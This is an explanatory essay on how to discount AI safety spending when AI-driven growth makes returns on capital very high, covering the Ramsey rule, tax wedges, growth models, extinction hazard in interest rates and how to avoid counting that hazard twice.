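# AI safety spending and the opportunity cost of capital when returns are very high

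## Two ways to discount the future: the return on capital and time preference

AI safety spending pays for research, testing and oversight meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its opportunity cost is the return the money would have earned if invested. That cost is easy to overlook when capital earns a few percent a year. But if AI came to do most human work, world output might grow at roughly 30 percent a year, about ten times faster than today. Economists call this explosive growth, and under it capital might return 20 or 30 percent a year.

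Suppose a government in such a world has a billion dollars. It can fund AI safety research, whose benefits arrive years later as fewer accidents and a smaller chance of catastrophe, or it can keep the money in investments that return 30 percent a year. If the money would otherwise have stayed invested for ten years, with all returns reinvested, it would have grown to about $13.8 billion, so the research needs to produce benefits worth at least that much by then. If the government instead raises the billion by taxing people who would have spent it, no investment returns are lost, and the research has to make up for the billion dollars of consumption those people give up now.

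Discounting is the arithmetic for such comparisons across time. It converts a cost or benefit at a later date into a present value, the sum today that is worth just as much. For a benefit B that arrives in T years,

PV = B / (1 + r)^T

where r is the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, part of the British government's manual for judging public projects, sets r at 3.5 percent after inflation for short-term proposals. At that rate a benefit of $1.41 billion in ten years justifies spending a billion now. At 30 percent it takes the full $13.8 billion.

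Two rates could serve as r. The return on capital, r_i, is what one more unit of investment earns society per year, before tax and after depreciation. The consumption discount rate, r_c, is the yearly rate at which the value of one more unit of consumption falls. When a planner sets r_c for a whole society, economists call it the social rate of time preference.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually calculate r_c with a rule that goes back to a 1928 article on saving by the mathematician Frank Ramsey. People who give up one unit of consumption today may want more than one unit back later, for two reasons. One is pure time preference, written ρ (rho), which means giving less weight to wellbeing simply because it comes later. The other is that they expect to be richer by then, and an extra unit does less for a rich person than for a poor one. η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra consumption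 falls as people get richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit; at η = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

In symbols, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to a person who consumes c. Giving up an amount p today for an amount b in T years leaves people exactly as well off when

p × c_0^(−η) = b × c_T^(−η) / (1 + ρ)^T

The left side is the wellbeing lost now. The right side is the wellbeing gained later, less the deduction for pure time preference. If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c_T is c_0 × (1 + g)^T, the starting level c_0 cancels, and the yearly rate at which b must exceed p is

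1 + r_c = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η

For small rates this is very nearly r_c = ρ + ηg, which is the Ramsey rule. The first term is impatience and the second is the effect of being richer later. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a review that the British Treasury commissioned, derive the rule with continuously compounded rates, for which it holds exactly. They note that the difference from ordinary yearly rates hardly matters in practice, since a continuous rate of 2.5 percent is a yearly rate of 2.532 percent. At 30 percent growth it does matter, as this illustration with ρ at 0.5 percent shows:

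| Yearly growth of consumption per person | η | Ramsey rule, ρ + ηg | Exact yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 2 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| 30% | 2 | 60.5% | 69.8% |

Philosophers and economists have argued for a century about whether ρ should be zero. With η = 1, ρ makes up a fifth of the discount rate in the slow economy but very little of it in the fast one, where the rate depends almost entirely on how much richer people become and how much that matters to them. With η = 2, a dollar of consumption five years away is worth 80 cents today if growth is 2 percent and about 7 cents if growth is 30 percent.

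The British rate of 3.5 percent comes from ρ = 0.5 percent, η = 1, growth of 2 percent and one further percentage point for catastrophic risk. In the summary volume of their review, Freeman and Groom recommend assuming lower growth (1.5 percent), a higher η (1.25) and a deduction of half a percentage point for rare disasters, which gives 1.875 percent. They round this to 2 percent after checking it against bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance, then add one percentage point for the risk of an average project. They warn against taking the rule too literally, because it assumes that one consumer can represent everyone and that future growth is known for certain.

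### How saving closes the gap and taxes open it

The Ramsey rule doesn't include the return on capital, but in an untaxed market where people save and borrow freely, that return and r_c end up equal. If a saver's r_c is 10 percent and investments return 30 percent, giving up a dollar now gets her $1.30 next year, which is worth $1.18 to her today, so she saves more. Saving more leaves her less to spend now and more next year, which makes a dollar now more valuable to her relative to a dollar next year and so raises her r_c. If many people do the same, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls. Extra saving stops being worthwhile once the two rates are equal.

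A tax on returns stops this process early. At a tax rate of 35 percent, the saver keeps 19.5 of the 30 percent and stops adding to her savings once her r_c reaches 19.5. Society still earns 30 percent on the marginal investment, because the other 10.5 points go to the treasury. Economists call the gap between r_i and r_c a wedge. Newell, Pizer and Prest (2023), in *The Shadow Price of Capital*, write the relation as

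r_i = r_c / (1 − tax rate)

and put the average American tax on capital since 1947 at about 35 percent. With r_c at 2 percent, that makes r_i 3.1 percent.

This wedge of about one point is much smaller than the one in American official guidance, which for years has paired a 3 percent consumption rate with a 7 percent investment return. A tax would have to take 57 percent of returns to explain that gap. Newell and colleagues attribute most of the excess to risk. Investors earned the historical 7 percent on risky assets, and roughly 4 points of it compensated them for the risk. Without those points the return is 3 percent, and after a 35 percent tax it is 1.95 percent, almost exactly the consumption rate they favour. The same correction would apply to a 30 percent return on AI-era capital, so any part of it that compensates investors for risk would not count toward the wedge.

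Factors other than taxes can also cause a wedge. Broughel (2021), in *Rehabilitating the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, points to people whose finances keep them from saving or borrowing as they would like, and to future generations, who cannot take part in today's markets. If most households could not invest in the companies that earned the high returns, their r_c could stay well below r_i even without a tax.

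### The two traditions

When the rates differ, an analyst has to choose how to discount. Spackman (2018), in *Social discounting*, dates the two main approaches to the 1960s. Followers of the opportunity-cost tradition discount at the return the funds would have earned in the private sector. Since the 1970s they have usually taken a weighted average of the pre-tax return on displaced investment, the after-tax return to people who save more, and the cost of foreign borrowing. Followers of the time-preference tradition discount at r_c.

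Burgess and Zerbe (2013), in *The most appropriate discount rate*, argue for using the opportunity cost of capital because a government should accept no project that returns less than the available alternatives. If it can earn 30 percent but chooses a project that earns 5, it could have invested the money instead, given the project's beneficiaries as much as the project would have, and had some left over. Freeman and Groom favour time preference, but they add that a rate far below market returns has the strange implication that a government would gain by buying back its bonds and, in the extreme, by nationalising every private industry. People can also observe market rates, but not the true rate of social time preference, even in hindsight.

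The argument for using time preference is that people get their wellbeing from consumption, so an analyst should convert every cost and benefit into consumption and discount it at the rate at which consumption loses value over time. *More appropriate discounting* (Moore, Boardman and Vining, 2013) still counts lost investment returns, but does so separately. It multiplies displaced investment by the shadow price of capital, which is the amount of present consumption worth as much as one unit of investment.

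An example from Newell and colleagues shows how far the methods can diverge. A policy takes one dollar out of capital today and yields $100 of benefits in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the $100 is worth 12 cents now, so the policy fails. But if the dollar would have paid households 7 cents a year forever, and they discount at 3 percent, they lose a stream worth $2.33 and gain benefits worth $5.20, so the policy leaves them better off. This result depends on households spending the 7 cents as they receive it. If they had reinvested everything for the century, the dollar would have grown to about $868, and rejecting the policy, as Burgess and Zerbe's rule does, would have been right. Much of the dispute is therefore about a factual question, what people would have done with the returns.

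The choice of discount rate also depends on what the project yields. Discounting at the opportunity cost of capital assumes that benefits are "just like cash", a phrase Broughel takes from Burgess, meaning that their recipients can reinvest them at the market return. Toll revenue can be reinvested this way, but cleaner air and a lower chance of an AI catastrophe cannot. Broughel concludes that the opportunity cost of capital and society's time preference are separate matters, and that a single rate usually cannot account for both.

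He also accuses the other camp of leaving out the adjustment for displaced investment in practice. Moore and Vining (2018) defend the omission on the ground that most government interventions mainly affect consumption. Broughel answers that the last dollar of public spending probably displaces more investment than the average dollar does. The two camps disagree less about the principle. Arnold Harberger and Glenn Jenkins, two leading advocates of the opportunity-cost rate whom Spackman quotes, regard economists who combine a low discount rate with a proper adjustment for lost capital as close allies. They call those who use the low rate without the adjustment the "real enemies of sound economics".

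Governments have not settled the matter either. Britain switched from opportunity cost to time preference in 2003, according to HM Treasury. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, proposed in 2023 to replace the 7 percent rate in its guidance on regulations with the shadow price of capital. It issued a revised text that November, then rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025) restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, which also has a 7 percent rate. Of the 109 respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey, 68 percent preferred time preference and 10 percent opportunity cost. The 14 academic experts among them were less sure. Six chose time preference,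 two chose opportunity cost and six could not decide.

### When both rates are very high

At today's rates, picking the wrong tradition often makes little difference. With r_c at 2 percent and r_i at 3.1 percent, the choice changes the present value of a benefit ten years away by about a tenth. If r_i is 30 percent, the same 35 percent tax makes r_c 19.5 percent. To justify spending the government's billion dollars, the research must then produce a benefit in ten years of $13.8 billion if the government discounts at r_i, or $5.9 billion if it discounts at r_c.

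Uncertainty about η also has a larger effect on r_c when growth is faster. Freeman and Groom consider values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain. With growth at 1.5 percent, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises r_c by 0.75 percentage points. With growth at 30 percent, it raises r_c from about 31 percent to 49 percent. British analysts can also check their estimate against the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which were near 2 percent in June 2026. Nobody has comparable data for an economy growing 30 percent a year.

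The Ramsey rule also takes the path of consumption as given and assumes that the project is small relative to it. A billion dollars is small relative to world consumption, but safety research that prevented a catastrophe would change that path. For projects that may alter the growth rate of the economy, Freeman and Groom recommend a full analysis of welfare effects instead of a standard discount rate. In their technical volume, they name catastrophic AI disruption as a possible case in which analysts cannot assign meaningful probabilities and discounting is useless, though they would accept that claim only rarely.

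Finally, r_c may exceed r_i, although economists in both traditions generally assume the reverse, which makes opportunity cost the stricter test. Growth of 30 percent with η at 2 puts r_c near 70 percent. If the government's billion came out of consumption, the research would have to bring benefits of about $200 billion in ten years, compared with $13.8 billion if the money came out of investment. An economy could not stay in that state for long without heavy subsidies to saving. People whose extra consumption lost value so quickly would save less and spend more now, until consumption grew more slowly or capital earned more. The return on capital, the growth rate and η therefore constrain one another, and an analyst who picks each separately may describe an economy that cannot exist.

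## Why explosive growth raises returns and discount rates together

Machines earn modest returns today because they need people to work with them. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, as Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and a country that adds equipment faster than workers has the same problem. Growth economists often write it as

Y = K^α × (BL)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and B is their productivity. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. If α is 0.35, doubling the capital stock without adding workers raises output by only 27 percent, and the output gained from one more machine falls by 36 percent.

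We can estimate the return on capital from rough world figures in *GATE* (2025), in which the research organisation Epoch AI describes its simulation of an economy undergoing automation. The simulation's default settings are world output of $110 trillion a year, $450 trillion of capital, an α of 0.35 and depreciation of 6.5 percent a year. With these settings, another dollar of capital adds 0.35 × 110/450, or 8.6 cents, to yearly output. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 6.5 cents of that, leaving a return of 2.1 percent.

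### When machines replace workers

If AI and robots could do everything a worker does, an extra machine would no longer have to wait for someone to operate it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the extreme case in which machines are perfect substitutes for people:

Y = AK + BL

A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, and can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. It is the same for the billionth machine as for the first. As capital accumulates, the workers' contribution BL becomes negligible and output is close to AK, so doubling capital doubles output. Investors can either lend their money or build machines with it, so the interest rate has to match a machine's return, A less depreciation.

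That return depends on A, which nobody knows. If the ratio of output to capital stayed the same as in GATE's starting year, A would be 110/450, or 24.4 cents of output per dollar of capital, and the return after depreciation would be about 18 percent. A return of 30 percent requires an A of 36.5 cents, about 50 percent higher. These figures are only illustrative, since full automation could raise or lower the ratio.

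Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for workers for this to work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace labour with capital. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that when σ is one or less, accumulating capital cannot sustain growth without better technology. When σ is above one, it can, although the exact threshold depends on the rest of the model. Extra machines still earn less than earlier ones in that case, but their return levels off above zero. σ appears to be below one today. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

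Rising wages could bring about the change even without a sudden fall in the price of robots. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which a robot worker costs a fixed amount to build. Nobody builds one while wages are low, but ordinary growth raises wages until a robot is cheaper than a human worker. From then on, capital can multiply without more people.

### What automated research adds

With A fixed, the return on capital is high but steady. Research can raise A, and automated research could raise it quickly. In the standard account that Trammell and Korinek use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

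(research effort)^λ / A^β

where λ shows how much extra effort helps and β how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. They take λ/β to be about one third for the whole economy. If AI automated research but production still depended on people, long-run growth would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to a half of it.

There could still be a rapid burst along the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. The burst might last long enough for researchers to learn to automate production too.

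Automating both creates a feedback loop, because more output pays for more machines, more machines do more research, and better technology raises the output of every machine. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this loop accelerates. If doubling every input people can accumulate multiplies output by 2^d, and λ/β is 0.32, growth keeps accelerating when d is above 0.68. If d were 1, doubling the factories, robots and energy would double output, so growth can keep accelerating even with considerable diminishing returns to these inputs. If growth does keep accelerating, the return on capital also keeps rising, and would go past 30 percent.

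The loop could also fail because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers are available. Inventors also lose their profits sooner if competitors improve on their work more quickly, which reduces the incentive to invest in research. Trammell and Korinek mention a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating part of the research process slows growth for this reason.

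### How much growth economists expect

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson's 2021 study put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100. They warn against much confidence in that estimate, because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Assuming that energy supplies keep up, Growiec and Prettner expect growth to approach the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year.

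One of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations leaves technology unchanged and treats AI workers as a stock that investors can buy. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. From the hardware prices of the time and a middle estimate of how much computation the brain performs, they arrive at a cost of $15,000 per AI worker. A saving rate of 20 percent is then enough. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Cheaper chips or better software would relax the condition again.

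The calculation also implies a return on capital, which Erdil and Besiroglu don't state. If saving a fifth of output makes the economy grow 30 percent a year, each invested dollar must add about $1.50 to yearly output, a return of 150 percent before depreciation. When output is proportional to capital and technology doesn't change, growth can equal the return only if people reinvest everything. An economy that grows 30 percent a year while consuming most of its output would therefore have a return well above 30 percent.

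### Bottlenecks, adjustment costs and fixed resources

The most common objection to these forecasts is that some tasks will still need people. Trammell and Korinek restate a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which output requires many complementary tasks, and machines can do only some of them. Once machines are plentiful, automating another task helps mainly by freeing workers for the tasks that limit production. Labour remains scarce, so extra machines still have diminishing returns. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate and need not explode.

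The return on capital in such an economy depends on whether automation advances faster than investment. Trammell and Korinek report a result by Korinek and Suh for when AI learns new tasks faster than firms can build the machines to do them. People then still do some work that machines could do. An extra machine can always take over some of that work, so its return does not fall, just as if Y = AK. If investment catches up, machines do every task they can, and returns decline.

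Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the one-off gain from partial automation. If machines become practically unlimited in all but a fraction f of tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. With a tenth of tasks left to people and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. With a quarter left and σ at one third, it rises eightfold. Spread over twenty years, that is growth of 26 percent a year in the first case and 11 percent in the second. In both, returns are high while the economy is still short of machines for the automated tasks, and they fall once it has enough.

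Erdil and Besiroglu consider the second set of numbers pessimistic but concede that unreliable AI makes it more plausible. If companies cannot trust AI systems to do as intended, they will keep people involved in the most important decisions, which will become the bottleneck. Safety research that made AI trustworthy would therefore also raise the return on capital.

A second limit is how fast the economy can build capital. GATE assumes that expanding the capital stock faster makes each unit more expensive. With its default setting, if investors add new machines equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, the last one costs 1 + x times the normal price. In an economy whose return would otherwise be 30 percent, with savers whose ρ is 1 percent and η is 2, this lowers the return by only about four points, to about 26 percent. The economy adds about 19 percent to its capital each year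 before depreciation, so the last unit costs $1.19 instead of the normal $1. That unit produces 36.5 cents of output a year and saves about 1.8 cents by making later expansion cheaper. Dividing the sum by 1.19 gives 32.2 percent, and subtracting 6.5 percent for depreciation gives 25.7 percent.

Land, energy and minerals are harder to multiply. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income today below 5 percent. If that share were fixed at 5 percent and capital earned the rest, a hundredfold increase in capital would lower its return before depreciation by about a fifth, from 36.5 to 29 percent. After depreciation, capital would still earn 22.5 percent. The return would keep falling slowly as capital grew, and growth would eventually stop unless technology kept improving. If production cannot do without some fixed resource, investors do worse, because the owners of that resource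 end up with nearly all income and the return on machines collapses.

Such a collapse does not seem close. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. But explosive growth uses up room to expand quickly, because at 30 percent a year, output increases a hundredfold in under 18 years.

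### How saving makes the two rates meet

A high return on capital (r_i) also raises the consumption discount rate (r_c). In today's economy, extra saving closes the gap between the two rates by lowering r_i and raising r_c. If output is proportional to capital, extra saving no longer lowers r_i, so the gap can close only through a rise in r_c.

Take a return of 30 percent after depreciation, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 2. If consumption per person grows at 2 percent, r_c is only 5 percent, so people save more and their consumption grows faster. They stop adding to their savings when

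30 = 1 + 2 × g

which gives growth of 14.5 percent a year. With yearly instead of continuous compounding it would be 13.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition, known as the Euler equation, from the choices of a single investor.

To keep consumption growing at 30 percent with these preferences, capital would have to return 61 percent.

In the next table, the return is 30 percent, ρ is 1 percent, and η varies. The last column is the share of income after depreciation that people have to save.

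| η | Yearly growth of consumption | Share of net income saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 97% |
| 1.45 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 48% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 32% |

r_c is 30 percent in every row. If people save as much as they want and can earn the full return, the discount rate equals that return, so an analyst who knows the return does not need η. Uncertainty about η then makes the growth rate uncertain instead. If the analyst assumes a growth rate first and then applies the Ramsey rule, a small change in η moves r_c by many percentage points.

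The saving rates are very high. At η = 2, people save about 58 percent of output before depreciation, while Epoch AI puts the current world figure at about 27 percent. If people did not raise their saving to the higher level immediately, r_c would stay below r_i for some time.

GATE does not calculate interest rates, because it models a planner who makes all investment decisions without markets. But its default preferences imply a discount rate for any rate of consumption growth. With ρ at 5 percent and η at 1.45, r_c is 34 percent when consumption grows by 20 percent and 48.5 percent when it grows by 30 percent.

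If research keeps raising A, then the return, consumption growth and r_c all rise together. Trammell and Korinek show that people will save enough for this acceleration to continue as long as η stays below some fixed limit. It could stop only if η kept rising as people got richer. Even a moderately high η, though, makes later riches much less attractive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, notes that when η is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, even with infinite consumption.

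Not every model predicts permanently high rates. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), AI shifts income to owners of capital, who save a larger share of it than workers do. The interest rate rises while the economy builds up its AI capital, but the additional saving lowers it over time. Saving can lower the rate only if returns fall as capital grows, so this result and the Y = AK result depend on opposite assumptions about how far machines can replace people.

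### When the rates come apart

Some apparent gaps between r_i and r_c come from measuring them in different units. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still require people. The number of machines grows quickly, while consumption grows more slowly. Machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, so an investor who earns 30 percent measured in machines earns less than 30 percent measured in consumer goods.

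The difference can be large. Suppose that doubling the machines in the consumer sector raises its output by 27 percent, as in the opening example, with ρ still at 1 percent and η at 2. The machine stock then grows 21.5 percent a year and consumption 7.5 percent. The price of a machine falls by about 14 percent a year relative to consumer goods, so the 30 percent return is only 16 percent when measured in consumption, which equals r_c. Even though saving is optimal here and there is no wedge, discounting consumer benefits at 30 percent would be a serious mistake. Trammell and Korinek regard this exact case as special because it requires a particular balance between people and machines in the consumer sector.

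A build-up can also hold consumption back further than households would choose. If governments or a few companies reinvested almost all the gains for five years while consumption grew 5 percent a year, r_c would be 11 percent during that time. It could then jump above 30 percent when the new output reached consumers, so no single discount rate would suit both the benefits that arrive before that point and those that arrive after it.

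Taxes on capital create a real gap between r_i and r_c. In an ordinary economy, the tax reduces saving, which makes capital scarcer and raises r_i. If Y = AK, returns to capital don't diminish, so r_i stays at 30 percent and r_c falls instead. With a 35 percent tax, savers keep 19.5 percent, and consumption growth drops from 14.5 to 9.25 percent. The tax could easily be higher. Trammell argues that unless the rich become far more generous, only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. With a 50 percent tax, r_c would be 15 percent.

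Research can add to the wedge because companies that improve AI rarely capture all the benefits. Others copy and build on what they learn, so society earns more from the investment than savers do. GATE has an optional setting for this gap. Competition for a share of future AI wealth can also separate market interest rates from the return on machines, a possibility that Maresca (2025) examines in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*.

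Many households may be unable to earn the high return. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Banks can narrow the gap by lending small savers' deposits to such companies. If an ordinary account paid close to 30 percent, even people living on wages would have a strong reason to save, and their r_c would rise toward r_i.

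Without such an account, their r_c depends on wage growth. Trammell and Korinek find no firm prediction for wages, which could rise quickly if people remained useful alongside machines, or fall if capital moved out of the equipment that makes workers productive. For a household that spends its wages as it earns them, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, wage growth of 2 percent a year gives an r_c of 5 percent. If wages fell 5 percent a year, its r_c would be minus 9 percent, and a dollar next year would be worth more to it than a dollar now.

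Average growth hides these differences. Suppose a tenth of the population owns the AI capital and starts with 30 percent of all consumption. The owners' consumption grows 14.5 percent a year and everyone else's grows 2 percent. Average growth is then 5.75 percent at first, which gives an r_c of 12.5 percent under the Ramsey rule, but the owners' rate is 30 percent and everyone else's is 5 percent. After twenty years the owners account for 84 percent of consumption, and the rate calculated from average growth has risen to 26 percent, although nobody's own rate has changed. If a safety project then brought equal benefits to everyone, nine-tenths of the benefits would go to people for whom a dollar ten years away is worth 61 cents, but an analyst using the 26 percent rate would value that dollar at 10 cents.

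## What a high interest rate does and does not say about safety

The discount rates so far have been high because people expected to be richer. They could also be high because people doubted that they would live to enjoy their savings. Let h, the extinction hazard, be the chance per year that humanity dies out. Someone who gives up consumption today for a payment in T years can use the payment only if humanity lasts that long, which has a probability of (1 − h)^T. With this factor, the calculation behind the Ramsey rule gives

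1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η / (1 − h)

or, when all the rates are small,

r = ρ + h + ηg

The safe real interest rate, r, is the after-inflation rate on a loan that the borrower is certain to repay unless humanity ends. It equals the consumption discount rate, r_c, of people who can lend and borrow freely.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets ρ at 1 percent and η at 1. If there is no danger of extinction and the economy grows 30 percent a year, r is 31 percent. But r would also be 31 percent if growth were only 1 percent and h were about 22 percent. (The simple sum would put h at 29 percent, but it is accurate only for small rates.) Research that halved h would be useless in the first economy and enormously valuable in the second, even though both have the same interest rate.

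The hazard doesn't always raise the rate. If an extra machine earns 30 percent no matter how many machines there are, r stays at 30 percent and people respond to the danger by saving less. Under the simple sum, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, a hazard h of 10 percent lowers consumption growth from 14.5 to 9.5 percent a year.

### Why good and bad AI could both raise rates

Chow and colleagues wanted to find out what investors expect from AI. They define aligned AI as AI that acts in line with human values and makes the world economy grow more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as AI that causes extinction. People who expect either one have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a 2026 version of the paper that makes the same argument.

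Chow and colleagues test the link with growth by comparing economists' ten-year growth forecasts with real interest rates in many countries. Their best data come from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the real return doesn't have to be estimated from an inflation forecast. When forecasters expected consumption to grow one percentage point faster, the real rate on these bonds was 0.65 points higher. Comparisons of changes over time, including those that use ordinary bonds, give an average of 0.53 points.

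The slope is an estimate of η, and it is lower than the values economists usually assume. With η at 0.53 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 30 percent would put r at about 17 percent rather than 31 percent. Even that figure extrapolates far beyond the data, because Chow and colleagues left out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explain at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

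There is no comparable record for extinction, so Chow and colleagues look at people who learned something new about how long they were likely to live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Most of these people could still expect relatives to outlive them, so a danger to everyone might reduce saving more. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found less saving where more people feared nuclear war, but Chow and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

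One objection is that hardly anyone borrows more because they expect extinction. A woman who runs up debts because she expects extinction within ten years is ruined if it doesn't happen, so she may prefer to plan for survival. Chow and colleagues' argument requires only that people save somewhat less, and professional investors could raise rates even if ordinary households ignored AI. Still, nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so an investor who thinks the market underestimates the danger can profit only by spending more beforehand or by selling bonds once other investors become worried too.

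Fast growth might also leave people as eager to save as before. Chow and colleagues mention that AI might bring new goods that people want badly enough to keep extra consumption valuable. The same could happen if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, since growth that lifts everyone equally would not satisfy them. In both cases, expecting fast growth would not raise interest rates, though expecting extinction still would.

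Uncertainty about growth can hide high expectations altogether. People save as a precaution against stagnation or decline, which lowers the interest rate. If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if the logarithm of consumption does), the formula becomes

r = ρ + h + ηg − ½ × η² × variance of growth

Suppose investors expect 10 percent growth, with ρ at 1 percent, η at 2 and no extinction risk. Without uncertainty, r would be 21 percent. If the standard deviation of growth is 30 percentage points, the last term subtracts 18 points and leaves r at 3 percent.

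### Competition for wealth before AI arrives

Interest rates could also rise because people want to be rich when AI takes over their jobs. In Maresca's 2025 model, AI replaces all human workers at some unknown date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household receives AI labour in proportion to

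(its capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, as if all workers owned the machines that replaced them. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more, and if λ is 2, it gets 21 percent more. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would divide AI labour this way.

He takes the probable arrival dates from forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The one-year interest rate rises to between 10 and 16 percent before AI arrives when λ is 1, but is about 3 percent when λ is 0, so competition for wealth accounts for most of the increase.

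The competition also pushes the interest rate above what machines yield. Owners of capital receive its output and may later receive AI labour as well, but lenders receive only interest, so they want compensation for the AI labour they might miss. Suppose machines yield 3 percent a year, AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving within the year, and an extra dollar of capital would then secure AI labour worth $3 in today's money. That chance is worth 9 cents, so lenders ask for about 12 percent. As everyone saves more, capital becomes plentiful and machines yield less, but interest rates stay high because owning capital still offers a chance of receiving AI labour.

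Since the amount of AI labour is fixed, the extra saving does not increase anyone's share. All households consume less in the meantime, and their relative positions end up the same as they would have been without the extra saving. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The difference between private and social returns matters a great deal for safety spending. In the illustration, a household that gives a dollar to safety research gives up 12 cents a year, but society gives up only 3 cents, because the other 9 would have come at the expense of other households. An analyst who took the return on capital (r_i) from the bond market would use 12 percent instead of 3 and overstate the opportunity cost fourfold. This result depends on a fixed supply of AI labour. If savings paid for additional AI workers, as in the growth models of the previous section, society would gain some of those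 9 cents too.

### How to avoid counting the hazard twice

When the market rate includes the extinction risk h, the whole rate is suitable for discounting most projects, because a bridge, for example, has no value if nobody is left to cross it. But a programme that reduces the risk of extinction lowers h itself, so an analyst who discounts its benefits at the old rate deducts for risk that the programme has removed.

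Suppose h is 10 percent, and ρ and growth together account for another 5 percent. The market rate is then 1.05/0.90 − 1, or 16.7 percent. A safety programme lowers h to 5 percent for the next ten years. For simplicity, we count only one benefit, the chance to be alive in year ten, and assume that people will value this at $100 when that year comes.

| Extinction hazard per year | Chance of surviving ten years | Present value of the $100 |
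|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | $21.41 |
| 5% | 59.9% | $36.76 |

The programme is worth the difference, $15.35. It raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, which is worth $25 in year ten, and discounting that $25 at 5 percent gives the same answer.

Discounting the $25 at the market rate of 16.7 percent gives only $5.35, which is too low. The 25 points already measure the programme's chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. Discounting at the market rate multiplies them by the old 34.9 percent chance of survival, as though the programme could save humanity only in worlds where humanity would have survived anyway. The error grows with time, and for a benefit twenty years away the result would be 12 percent of the correct value.

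An estimate of a programme's benefit should include any danger that remains afterwards. If the programme halved the hazard h for one year and h then returned to 10 percent, the chance of surviving ten years would rise by less than two points and the benefit would be $1.19. If the danger ended after that first year, the same programme would raise the chance of survival by five points and be worth $3.07. A programme that gets humanity through a short dangerous period is therefore worth more than one that delays a lasting danger, even if both remove the same risk in their first year.

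Comparing the programme with an investment can lead to the same mistake. A fund that earns 16.7 percent a year multiplies its money by 4.67 in ten years, but there is a 34.9 percent chance that anyone will be around to spend it. Averaged over survival and extinction, the money grows by a factor of 1.63, or 5 percent a year. The programme's benefit of $25 is averaged in the same way, so the programme has to match a 5 percent return.

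The British discount rate of 3.5 percent includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk, which can cause a smaller version of the problem. If a programme removed that risk, an analyst who still used the full 3.5 percent would undervalue the programme's benefits thirty years from now by about a quarter.

### What bond markets show

Real interest rates in 2026, such as the roughly 2 percent on British inflation-linked bonds, are far below the levels in these examples. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

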